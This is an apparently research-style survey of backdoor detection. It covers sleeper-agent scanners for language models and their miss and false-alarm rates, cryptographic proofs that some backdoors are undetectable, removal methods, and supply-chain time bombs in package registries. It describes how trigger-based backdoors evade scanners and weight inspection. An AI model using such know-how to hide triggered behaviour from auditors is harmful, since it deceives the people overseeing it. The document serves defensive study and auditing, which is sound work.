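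The set-up also made detection easier. Four fifths of the training examples (1,600 of 2,000) were poisoned, although Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small and nearly constant number can be enough even for large models. The triggers were plain English requests about passwords, files and bank accounts, which can come up in ordinary conversation, while a meaningless string of characters would be much harder to find. The payload was a printed label naming the type of attack, so the tester could recognise it by keyword, which would not work for a subtle security hole in otherwise good code.

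Hasan and Hossain argue that the low recall per prompt matters less than it seems, because a tester needs only one success. If prompt $j$ succeeds with probability $\pi_j$, and the prompts are independent, the chance of catching the model with $N$ prompts is

$$
P = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-\pi_j)
$$

If each of 20 prompts independently has a 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.808^{20}$, or 98.6%. An auditor who trusted this calculation would expect to miss about one backdoored model in seventy.

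The hits were spread unevenly across the models. The 20 prompts produced ten hits on Qwen-3, seven on Mistral, four on Granite-4.0, one each on Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none on Gemma-3. If every prompt had the same independent 19.2% chance of a hit on every model, a given model would have no hits about 1.4% of the time. At least one of the six models would have none about 8% of the time, so a single model without hits could still be chance. But three models with at most one hit each would occur less than 1% of the time.

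The prompts succeed or fail together because they all go to the same model, and some models do not drift towards their triggers. They therefore cannot be treated as independent draws with one common chance of success. The probability given by the formula approaches 1 only if $\pi_j$ is well above zero for the model being tested. For Gemma-3 it may be close to zero, and then two hundred starting prompts would be hardly more likely to find the trigger than twenty. When the prompts find no trigger, a tester cannot tell from outside whether the model is clean or, like Gemma-3, has a trigger it does not drift towards.

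### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, built a much broader test. They backdoored a few hundred versions of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using several kinds of trigger and payload. One trigger is a style of writing, so no single word or phrase activates the payload.

Hughes and colleagues also gave the defender more help than Microsoft does. They think nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do, partly because models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. Mechanically, the instruction is a trigger and the Spanish answer is a payload. A detector that assumes nothing cannot tell this from an attack. So they let the defender know the payload and read the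 weights, and hid only the trigger and the training data.

Even with this help, a standard method that searches for a prompt that produces the known payload never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did an improved version. Both instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get any model to drop its safety rules. A third method, which measures how sharply a single token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing requests, recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.

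Trying tokens one by one found the trigger in several models when it was a single token. But many other tokens also produced the payload, because the crude poisoning had damaged the models and made them easy to jailbreak. Qin and colleagues also knew the bad behaviour in advance, but their methods failed on realistic triggers that depend on meaning.

Detecting that a model had been poisoned was much easier than finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues report that their backdoored models were recognisably "weird", for example because they were easier to jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, says in its abstract that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors". A flag might be enough for the firm, since it can download a different model without learning the trigger. But a more careful attacker would leave fewer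 signs of damage, and Hughes and colleagues doubt that any developer would put models poisoned this crudely into production.

Several researchers have concluded that auditors should compare weights instead of searching for prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that auditors cannot rely on any set of test inputs, however large and varied, to include an unknown trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in a fine-tuned model and its original. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in their test models, some of which had planted backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also uses a second, publicly available model alongside the suspect one, and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

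The argument for comparison grew stronger in November 2026, when Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described Lazarus, the backdoor that Papailiopoulos and other Microsoft researchers had planted by editing neurons, without retraining the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues had designed Microsoft's February scanner for backdoors learned from examples, so its assumptions don't cover this kind. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits when it had them examine the weights. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) quotes Papailiopoulos as saying that reliable detection still requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

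The comparison is simple if the firm runs the developer's own release, because any difference is suspect. It is harder with a modified model. *Ghost Hunt* counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that they have been edited so they no longer refuse requests. Each differs from its original for a reason the uploader states, so the auditor has to work out whether the stated edit accounts for all of the difference.

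### False alarms when backdoors are rare

A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models sounds safe to use. But 13 is a small number. If the scanner's true false-alarm rate were $f$, it would pass 13 clean models in a row with probability $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
$$

A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still pass this test without a mistake about one time in twenty. The real rate is probably much lower, but the experiment cannot rule out 21% at the usual 95% confidence level.

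Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how common backdoors are. If a share $\pi$ of models is backdoored and the scanner catches a fraction $d$ of them, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$
\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}
$$

If one in a thousand of the 9,000 abliterated models has a backdoor, that is nine models. At the detection rate in Microsoft's test, 41 out of 47 or about 87%, the scanner would find about eight of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 90 clean models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, it would flag nearly 1,900 clean models.

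The one-in-a-thousand figure is hypothetical, because the true share of models with malicious backdoors is unknown. Bullwinkel et al., Hasan et al. and Hughes et al. all tested models that researchers had deliberately poisoned, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. If the true share is below one in a thousand, an even smaller proportion of alarms would be real.

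Microsoft's scanner has the advantage of giving a candidate phrase with each alarm, so a person can type the phrase in and see what happens. Ninety such checks would be tedious for a hub but possible. The checker would still need to decide whether an odd response was malicious or harmless, like the response to "Respond Spanish:". That decision would be harder with a method that reports only that a model looks unusual.

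The same arithmetic applies to the firm's single model. On the assumed figures, the chance that it has a backdoor is one in 1,000 before the scan. A pass from a scanner that catches 87% of backdoors lowers that chance to about one in 7,700. But if half of all backdoors had triggers the scanner could not find, such as a style or a meaning, a pass would lower it only to about one in 1,800. The firm's confidence should therefore depend less on the scanner's published score than on whether attackers use the kind of trigger it can detect, and there is very little public evidence about that.

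### A test that could settle it

The most informative experiment would be a blind contest with more variety and far more clean models. One team would plant backdoors using several methods, with phrases, dates, topics and styles as triggers and with subtle payloads. A second team would receive the models without knowing the triggers, the payloads or how many models were backdoored. TrojAI shows that a public contest is practical, although BAIT ranked high on a leaderboard and still did worse on models made by others.

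A scanner would have to find 29 out of 29 different triggers of a given kind to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in ten. Testing it on 41 copies of the DEPLOYMENT marker would not be a substitute. On the 9,000 abliterated models, false alarms would outnumber real finds unless the false-alarm rate were below about 0.09%. To demonstrate a rate that low, the scanner would have to scan roughly 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. The clean models should be ordinary fine-tuned ones from a public hub, with all their harmless quirks, because those are what an auditor would be scanning.

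Contestants should report their results separately for each kind of trigger. If scanners found nearly every phrase and almost no styles, the firm could treat a clean scan as good evidence that a model has no trigger phrase, but not as evidence that it has no trigger style. Even a perfect score would not rule out specially constructed backdoors, which no efficient test can find, according to some mathematical proofs. The team planting the backdoors should also be able to practise against the scanners beforehand, since Bullwinkel and colleagues have published how their scanner works and a real attacker can read it.

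## What has been proved about finding backdoors in weights

The scanners described so far all missed some backdoors. A better scanner might catch more, but cryptographers have proved that no scanner can catch every backdoor in some kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they assume. The broadest proof applies to an examiner who can only query the model. For an examiner who can read the weights, the proofs cover networks quite unlike today's language models.

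### Detection as a guessing game

Cryptographers define "undetectable" by a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and hands the examiner a clean model if it lands heads and a backdoored one if it lands tails. The examiner runs any efficient test and guesses which it was. If $p$ is the probability of a correct guess, the examiner's advantage is

$$
\text{Adv} = |2p - 1|
$$

An examiner's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient examiner shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, for example as the attacker's secret key gets longer. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The examiner may know exactly how the attacker's method works, but not the attacker's key or random choices.

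In the game, the examiner only has to decide whether a backdoor is present. An examiner who could find the trigger would win easily, so a proof of undetectability also rules out any efficient method that reliably finds the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between a black-box examiner, who can only query the model, and a white-box examiner, who receives its full description, including every weight. White-box undetectability is much harder for an attacker to achieve because the weights, as well as the outputs, must show no detectable sign of the backdoor.

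Both versions need a distribution of clean models for comparison. In the 2022 definition, these are the models that an honest run of a particular training method would produce. Nobody can write down this distribution for a large modern network, which has complicated later proofs.

### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier will approve it. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate.

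By their black-box theorem, every training method can be backdoored in a way that no efficient examiner can detect by queries, as long as one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The trigger is a valid digital signature contained in the input. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of the key can make one, so an examiner would have to forge one to set off the backdoor. Even an examiner who could query the original model alongside the backdoored one could not find an input on which they differ. Collecting triggered inputs would not help anyone make new ones, so a bank that blocked every trigger it had seen would still be vulnerable to new ones.

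The part of the network that checks signatures may be visible to an examiner who opens the file, so the black-box theorem does not protect the attacker from this kind of inspection. But fine-tuning might not remove that part. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training procedure. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that the training had no effect.

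The white-box theorems are much narrower. Both concern networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between input and output.

The first covers random Fourier features, a method that draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. The second covers a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard. That problem is to detect that random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction, which involves only a few coordinates.

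In both cases the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The company could therefore prove to the bank that it had run the right program on the right data and still deliver a backdoored model. The proof would also have to cover where the random numbers came from.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the first of these backdoors needs specialised cryptographic software. They built it with two ordinary numerical libraries and, in statistical tests, found no difference from clean models in either the weights or the behaviour. A finite set of tests is weaker evidence than a proof against all efficient tests, and they did not reproduce the argument that links detection to lattice problems. But the experiment suggests that practical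 difficulty would not stop an attacker.

The attacker triggers the white-box backdoors by adding the same secret key to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input can trigger the backdoor on others. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

### Deep image classifiers and a dispute about "clean"

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended the white-box result to already trained image classifiers with many layers. The theorem covers classifiers that end in a fixed number of fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before. If sparse PCA is hard, no efficient examiner with all the weights can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean reference model, except with an advantage that tends to zero as those layers get wider.

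The theorem gives no rate at which the advantage falls, so it cannot be used to calculate the examiner's chances on a network of a particular size. Cryptographers normally require the advantage to fall faster than any fixed power of $1/n$, where $n$ measures the size of the problem, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than that.

The clean reference model is more controversial. Since nobody knows the distribution of weights that honest training produces, Choudhary and colleagues made their own by adding random noise to some of a clean classifier's weights. The noise is small enough that the classifier's answers stay the same on nearly all inputs. Their theorem is that an examiner cannot tell noise alone from noise that contains a backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy weights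 are "no longer a naturally occurring model weight distribution".

Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass the noisy model, because whether a model has a backdoor depends on how it behaves, and the noisy model behaves like the original. If the detector cannot distinguish the noisy model from the backdoored one, it must pass the backdoored one too.

This works against a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but an auditor can tolerate rejecting some. If honest developers do not add noise to finished models, the noise is itself a reason to reject a model, and the theorem does not rule out detecting it. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the original weights would certainly notice the noise. The theorem is therefore most worrying for a firm that has no original for comparison and does not know what normal weights look like.

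The experiments also show how far a real network can be from the theoretical limit. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for two of the architectures Choudhary and colleagues tested.

| Architecture | Original | Noise only | Noise and backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

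An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect from ResNet-18 could usually have told the last two columns apart with a set of test photographs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, but it means the attacker was not protected at this size. The Vision Transformer lost almost no accuracy, so the same check would have helped little. Across all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, equivalent to guessing right 56% of the time.

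Eggen and colleagues backdoor image networks by strengthening a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. This avoids artificial noise, but it also means giving up a proof of undetectability. They conjecture that telling their backdoored networks from clean ones is infeasible, and support this with tests against existing defences.

### When more computing power does not help

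All the white-box results so far assume an examiner with limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that limit in July. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix that turns $n$ numbers into a smaller number $m$, and training never changes this matrix.
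- The remaining layers, taken together, can stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs only by a bounded factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For these networks, Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the honest models and the backdoored ones. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

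$$
d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|
$$

No test, however long it runs, can have an alarm rate on backdoored models that exceeds its rate on clean ones by more than $d_{\text{TV}}$. By the theorem, this total variation distance is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compressed a million numbers into a hundred, $\sqrt{m/n}$ would be 0.01. On that rough figure, a test that flagged 5% of clean models would flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones.

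This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that the backdoor lets the trainer do something nobody else can. Given any input, the trainer can produce a different one that the model maps to almost the same output. They demonstrate this with a picture of an ankle boot from a set of fashion images. The model's output for the original picture is much closer to its output for the altered picture than to its output for another picture of an ankle boot.

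An attacker could use such pairs to make a system treat two different things as the same. This is much more limited than the sleeper agents' payloads, because the theorem does not provide a way to make a model write insecure code on command.

Honestly trained networks of this design also contain such pairs, but no efficient method can find them. The trainer of a backdoored network has arranged to know one in advance. The files are almost alike because most of the difference between the two cases is in what the trainer knows, which an audit of the file cannot examine. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use the same secret to prove they made the model.

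They also criticise the lattice-based backdoor of 2022, saying that someone without its key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model) than the key provides. So a backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no real advantage over other attackers.

### Triggers taught through labels

The attackers in these theorems tamper with weights or random numbers, but in many published language model backdoors, the attacker only supplies training examples with wrong answers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot have the one-sided advantage that a digital signature gives.

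Kaneko describes the trigger as a rule $V$, with $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ should set off the backdoor and $V(x) = 0$ otherwise. The attacker labels $m$ training inputs by this rule and trains a model on them. The rule can affect training only through those labels, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor is later meant to work on.

If the training succeeds, the backdoor fires on nearly all triggers and on hardly anything else. Anyone can then run the model on a new input $x$ and check whether the backdoor fires, which will nearly always match $V(x)$. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning $V$ from $m$ labelled examples. A defender with $m$ labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good copy of $V$.

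The errors carry over as well. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the share of triggers on which the attacker's backdoor fails to fire, and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of other inputs on which it fires by mistake. If $h$ is the rule read off from a model with those error rates, then

$$
\Pr[h(x) \neq V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]
$$

If an attacker can teach a model a rule through labels, a defender can therefore reconstruct that rule with no more examples than the attacker used. The attacker cannot use labels to teach a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as the check of a secret-key signature is meant to be. Hiding a key in the weights does not help, because the key could reach the weights only through the labels.

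Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, whose key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With the harder rule, both stayed at chance.

This result does not conflict with the 2022 theorems, which let the attacker use other channels. Kaneko lists several channels that can fall outside the result, including random numbers, direct changes to the weights, and training inputs optimised to suit the rule.

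The result is about reconstructing a rule from known triggers. Kaneko distinguishes this from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger, and removing the behaviour. Like a probe, the method needs triggered inputs, which the firm with the coding assistant does not have at the start. The firm could get some from adversarial testing, or from its logs after an incident. But if the attacker trained the model on several hundred triggers, the guarantee would require the firm to collect about as many, and some of those could come from separate incidents. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's training procedure, apart from the rule itself.

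Kaneko tried replacing the correct labels with ones produced by an existing method for finding triggers. For one family of rules, these labels were enough to reconstruct rules of moderate complexity, but they needed more examples than the correct labels did, and the extra number grew with the complexity of the rule. A scanner can therefore supply some of the missing information, if it can find the trigger.

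### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One defense against backdoors starts from an old method for correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, so that results wrap around like hours on a clock, but it gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then have it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels. Each of the three calls fails at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common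 answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never needs to know which inputs were faulty.

The same idea can work on a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as lying close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose an attacker has corrupted such a model's answer at a chosen point $x^*$. The defender picks random pairs of points, each pair on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both points, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the correct answer at $x^*$. A random point rarely falls where the attacker has tampered, and taking the median of many such estimates removes the effect of the occasional bad one. The defender needs no correct examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs to the function. Learning a linear function from scratch, by contrast, needs at least about as many examples as the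 function has inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the answers after this treatment are essentially those of a clean model, whatever the attacker supplied. They make no security assumption about the model. It must be accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with a random sample. They do assume that the correct answers have the simple form and that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region.

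Removal can also require the supplied model to be extremely accurate. For a linear function of $n$ inputs, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is usually within $\delta/20n$. For a model that predicts house prices from 1,000 measurements, guaranteeing a repaired price within $1,000 would require both the true prices and the model's predictions to follow a linear formula to within five cents for most houses. If the true prices deviate from the formula by ordinary random noise, an improved method tolerates larger errors but also uses some correct examples.

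The requirement becomes impractical for more complicated formulas. For a degree-two polynomial in 1,000 inputs, which can include products of pairs of inputs, the proof requires the model to be about 400 billion times more accurate than the repaired answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some loss of accuracy from the repair is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

The paper also gives a method that outputs an entire clean model instead of repairing one answer at a time. It works for functions largely determined by a few strong patterns in the inputs, such as shallow decision trees, and for some of these it uses fewer resources than training a new model.

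Adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers would need less knowledge of the task. This partial defence, proposed in the 2022 paper, works only if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that changes the input more.

### What follows for language models

The black-box theorem is the most relevant to a firm that rents its model. It covers models that return a label or a number, not free text, but its proof treats the model as an arbitrary function, so a backdoor is no easier to find in a larger or deeper network. If the provider is dishonest, testing with prompts alone cannot rule out a backdoor, however many prompts the customer tries. The provider could also put the check for a trigger in ordinary code around the model, where the customer would never see it.

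A firm that downloads the weights is in a less certain position. No theorem described here shows that someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model of the kind developers now train. The networks in the 2022 result have one hidden layer, the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a first layer that training does not change, and the theorem on trained classifiers concerns images.

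Two other research groups have results that apply more closely to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Kalavasis and co-authors achieved white-box undetectability for a class of language models by using obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that it still runs but nobody can learn anything useful about how it works. The method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor in the comparison must contain scrambled programs. Eggen and colleagues describe a construction by Draguns and co-authors for transformers, the architecture of most language models. No efficient examiner can trigger its backdoor, even with all the weights, but the examiner might still see that something is there.

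Apart from the total variation bound, the impossibility results for examiners assume that certain problems are hard to solve. If someone found an efficient way to solve the relevant lattice problems or sparse PCA, the guarantees that depend on their hardness would fail. That would not automatically produce a scanner for language models, because their backdoors need not resemble the ones in the proofs.

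The theorems also show only that some backdoors escape detection, so a fixed trigger phrase planted by careless fine-tuning may still be detectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open in 2022 whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive further training. An answer for transformers would matter to anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Research on removing backdoors is at an even earlier stage, because all the known guarantees apply only when there is a simple description of the correct answers, and nobody has one for writing code.

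## Whether code review can find a time bomb in a software package

The trigger of a time bomb is in code that programmers can read, unlike a trigger in model weights. But it is hard to get someone to read the right lines before the trigger date. In November 2025, a security company found a time bomb 21 months before it was set to activate.

### Nine packages with dates in 2027 and 2028

In 2023 and 2024, someone using the name shanhai666 published 12 packages on NuGet, the main public registry for software built on Microsoft's .NET platform. In *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, written for the security company Socket, Pandya (2025) reported that nine of the packages contained sabotage code and three were harmless. By 5 November 2025, when Socket alerted NuGet, users had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times.

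The packages worked as advertised. Most of them help a program read and write a database, and Pandya says 99% of the code was legitimate and worked. The malicious part was about 20 lines among thousands. One package, Sharp7Extend, connects programs to Siemens controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. It included a complete, unaltered copy of the well-known library whose name it imitated.

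| Package | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One package for SQL Server databases | After 8 August 2027 | Each query has a 20% chance of ending the program |
| Packages for PostgreSQL and SQLite, and another for SQL Server | After 29 November 2028 | The same |
| Sharp7Extend | From installation until 6 June 2028 | Each operation has a 20% chance of ending the program |
| Sharp7Extend | From 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts | About 80% of commands to the controller silently fail |

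The targets were databases and industrial controllers, not AI software. But the firm with the coding assistant gets its packages from the same kind of registry, and a date check would work just as well in those packages.

### What test runs could show

Suppose a tester installs one of the database packages and runs $n$ queries. On Pandya's figures, the chance of seeing at least one crash is

$$
P(n) =
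\begin{cases}
0 & \text{before the trigger date} \\
1 - 0.8^{n} & \text{after it}
\end{cases}
$$

Before the activation date, a tester could run a million queries and get only correct answers. After that date, a program crashes after about five queries on average and has an 89% chance of crashing within ten. Pandya calculates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would fail in about three seconds.

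The tester could set the test machine's clock forward to January 2029, and any of the database packages would then almost certainly crash within a few dozen queries. The crashes in Sharp7Extend stop in June 2028, so the tester would also need to run that package under today's date. The test would have to last more than 90 minutes and check that the controller had received its commands, because failed commands appear to succeed.

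Sharp7Extend was less well hidden than Pandya suggests. He writes that developers who test it will find that it works as expected, but by his own figures, ten operations on the first day would have had an 89% chance of ending the program. A developer might have blamed the network or faulty hardware. Testers of the database packages would have seen no such failures.

### What a reader could see

The SQL Server package with the 2027 date stores the year, month and day as ordinary numbers in the code. The next lines compare them with the current time and end the program. A reviewer who reached those lines could ask why a database library does this without any specialist training. The packages with the 2028 date store it as a single 13-digit number, which is harder to recognise. Sharp7Extend looks for an encrypted date in a settings file, never finds one, and uses a random delay instead. But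 all of these packages check the current time, and the command that ends the program is plainly visible in the code.

Malicious code is hard to find in NuGet packages because they usually contain compiled programs. A reviewer first has to turn them back into readable code, then find the 20 malicious lines among thousands. The publisher had also given these malicious packages different author names, which made them look unrelated. They stayed on the registry for ten months to almost three years before Socket reported them.

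Socket sells the scanner that flagged the code, so its report is partly an advertisement. But the report includes the relevant lines of code, so readers can see the date comparison themselves. The packages were still available when Pandya wrote. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* describes them as removed, but removal does not delete copies already installed. If a company added the 2027 package to a product in 2024 and has not checked since, the product still contains a working time bomb.

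The dates and sabotage code that the 2025 inspection found were already in the files when the packages first appeared. For these nine packages, one audit at that time could have been enough, provided that the auditor read the code rather than only running it.

### Why a perfect checker is impossible

In the 1980s, the early computer virus researcher Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus. The argument also works for time bombs. Suppose a checker $D$ could correctly label every program "harmful" or "harmless". Someone could then write a program $C$ that runs $D$ on $C$ itself and does the opposite of what $D$ predicts. If the answer is "harmful", $C$ stops without doing anything, and if it is "harmless", $C$ deletes the user's files. Either way $D$ is wrong about $C$, so no such checker can exist.

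Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It covers every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No checker can decide such a property correctly for all programs. To see why this includes harm, take any harmless computation $A$ and build a program $P_A$ that runs $A$ and then deletes a file. Then

$$
P_A \text{ does harm} \iff A \text{ eventually finishes}
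$$

A perfect detector of harm would therefore reveal whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every computation.

These theorems apply to a checker that must be right about every possible program. A reviewer has only one package to judge and can reject it for being too hard to understand. The mistakes this policy produces are rejections of harmless packages. The theorems also do not rule out checking whether a line compares the clock with a fixed date, and asking what that line is for. This check is easier than deciding whether the package will ever do harm, because it depends only on what the line contains and not on everything the package might do.

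In practice, reviewers struggle more with ambiguity than with undecidability. Plenty of legitimate programs check dates, for example to end a free trial or to replace an expired security certificate. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes the same problem in npm, the main JavaScript registry, where harmful and harmless packages call the same operating-system functions. A detection tool therefore has to infer what the author intended from what the code can do. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* adds that scanners such as the company's own GuardDog recognise a malicious package only if someone has written a rule for the signs it contains.

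### XZ Utils and the trusted maintainer

A reviewer who trusts the author of a change may read it less carefully. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The backdoor was triggered by a message signed with that key, so nobody else could set it off by testing.

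Reading the public source code would not have been enough either. Jia Tan had disguised the payload as test data, and the complete instructions for building it into the finished program were only in the release files, not in the public repository where most reviewers would look.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor about five weeks after its release. He was investigating why logins on one of his test machines were taking about half a second longer than usual, not auditing XZ. If the malicious code had run faster, he might have had no reason to look. When he found it, the backdoor had reached development versions of several Linux distributions but not their main stable releases.

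### AI packages that attackers took over in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main Python registry. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and login keys and sent them to the attackers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, and users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and published the intervals.

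The first warning to PyPI came from a company whose laptop had frozen. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a plugin in the code editor Cursor, connected through MCP, had installed LiteLLM as a dependency six minutes after the upload. A bug in the malware then made it launch copies of itself until the laptop stopped responding. The firm with the coding assistant could have acquired LiteLLM the same way, without anyone there choosing it.

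The LiteLLM malware had no date trigger. PyPI describes it as running on installation, and FutureSearch found that the version it examined ran whenever Python started. A day-one audit of LiteLLM would still have missed it, because the harmful version did not exist yet. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and fetched the latest one. LiteLLM's own ready-made server image pinned its packages and was not affected. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own code.

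Five weeks later, attackers published two malicious versions of Lightning, a library for training models with about 8 million downloads a month. This payload ran when a program imported the library. Plate (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs in *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave*, reports that the company flagged the first version five minutes after its upload and that PyPI quarantined it more than two hours after that. Despite the fast detection, people could still install the package until PyPI acted.

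Reviewers could have found the attacks on Lightning and LiteLLM without understanding the malware, by checking the published packages against the projects' public repositories. Hopper (2026), in *lightning pypi compromise import time supply chain attack*, notes that neither malicious version of Lightning matched a release in its repository. FutureSearch found the same mismatch for LiteLLM. The LiteLLM project later compared its older releases, back to version 1.78.0, with their source code and listed the ones that matched.

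Voss describes how the attackers who took over Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, first published a clean package with a name close to that of a popular date library. They then made 144 Mastra packages depend on it. An early audit of the decoy would have found nothing wrong. The attackers later used it to deliver a malicious script that ran on installation.

### How rare real delays are

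Security researchers sort malicious packages by when they act: when someone installs them, when a program imports them, or later, when the program runs. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, examined a public collection in which 16,223 malicious packages had a recorded trigger. Of these, 15,583 acted on installation and 594 on download. Only 46, or about 0.3%, had any other trigger. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 219 newly discovered PyPI packages: 94.4% acted on installation, 4.2% on import and the rest at run time.

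*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) covers 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 43% acted at run time, and 41% checked some condition before acting, such as whether the application was in live use or how much money was in a cryptocurrency wallet. Some checked whether an internet address existed, which it might not in an isolated test environment. So even a package that acts on installation may do nothing on the auditor's machine.

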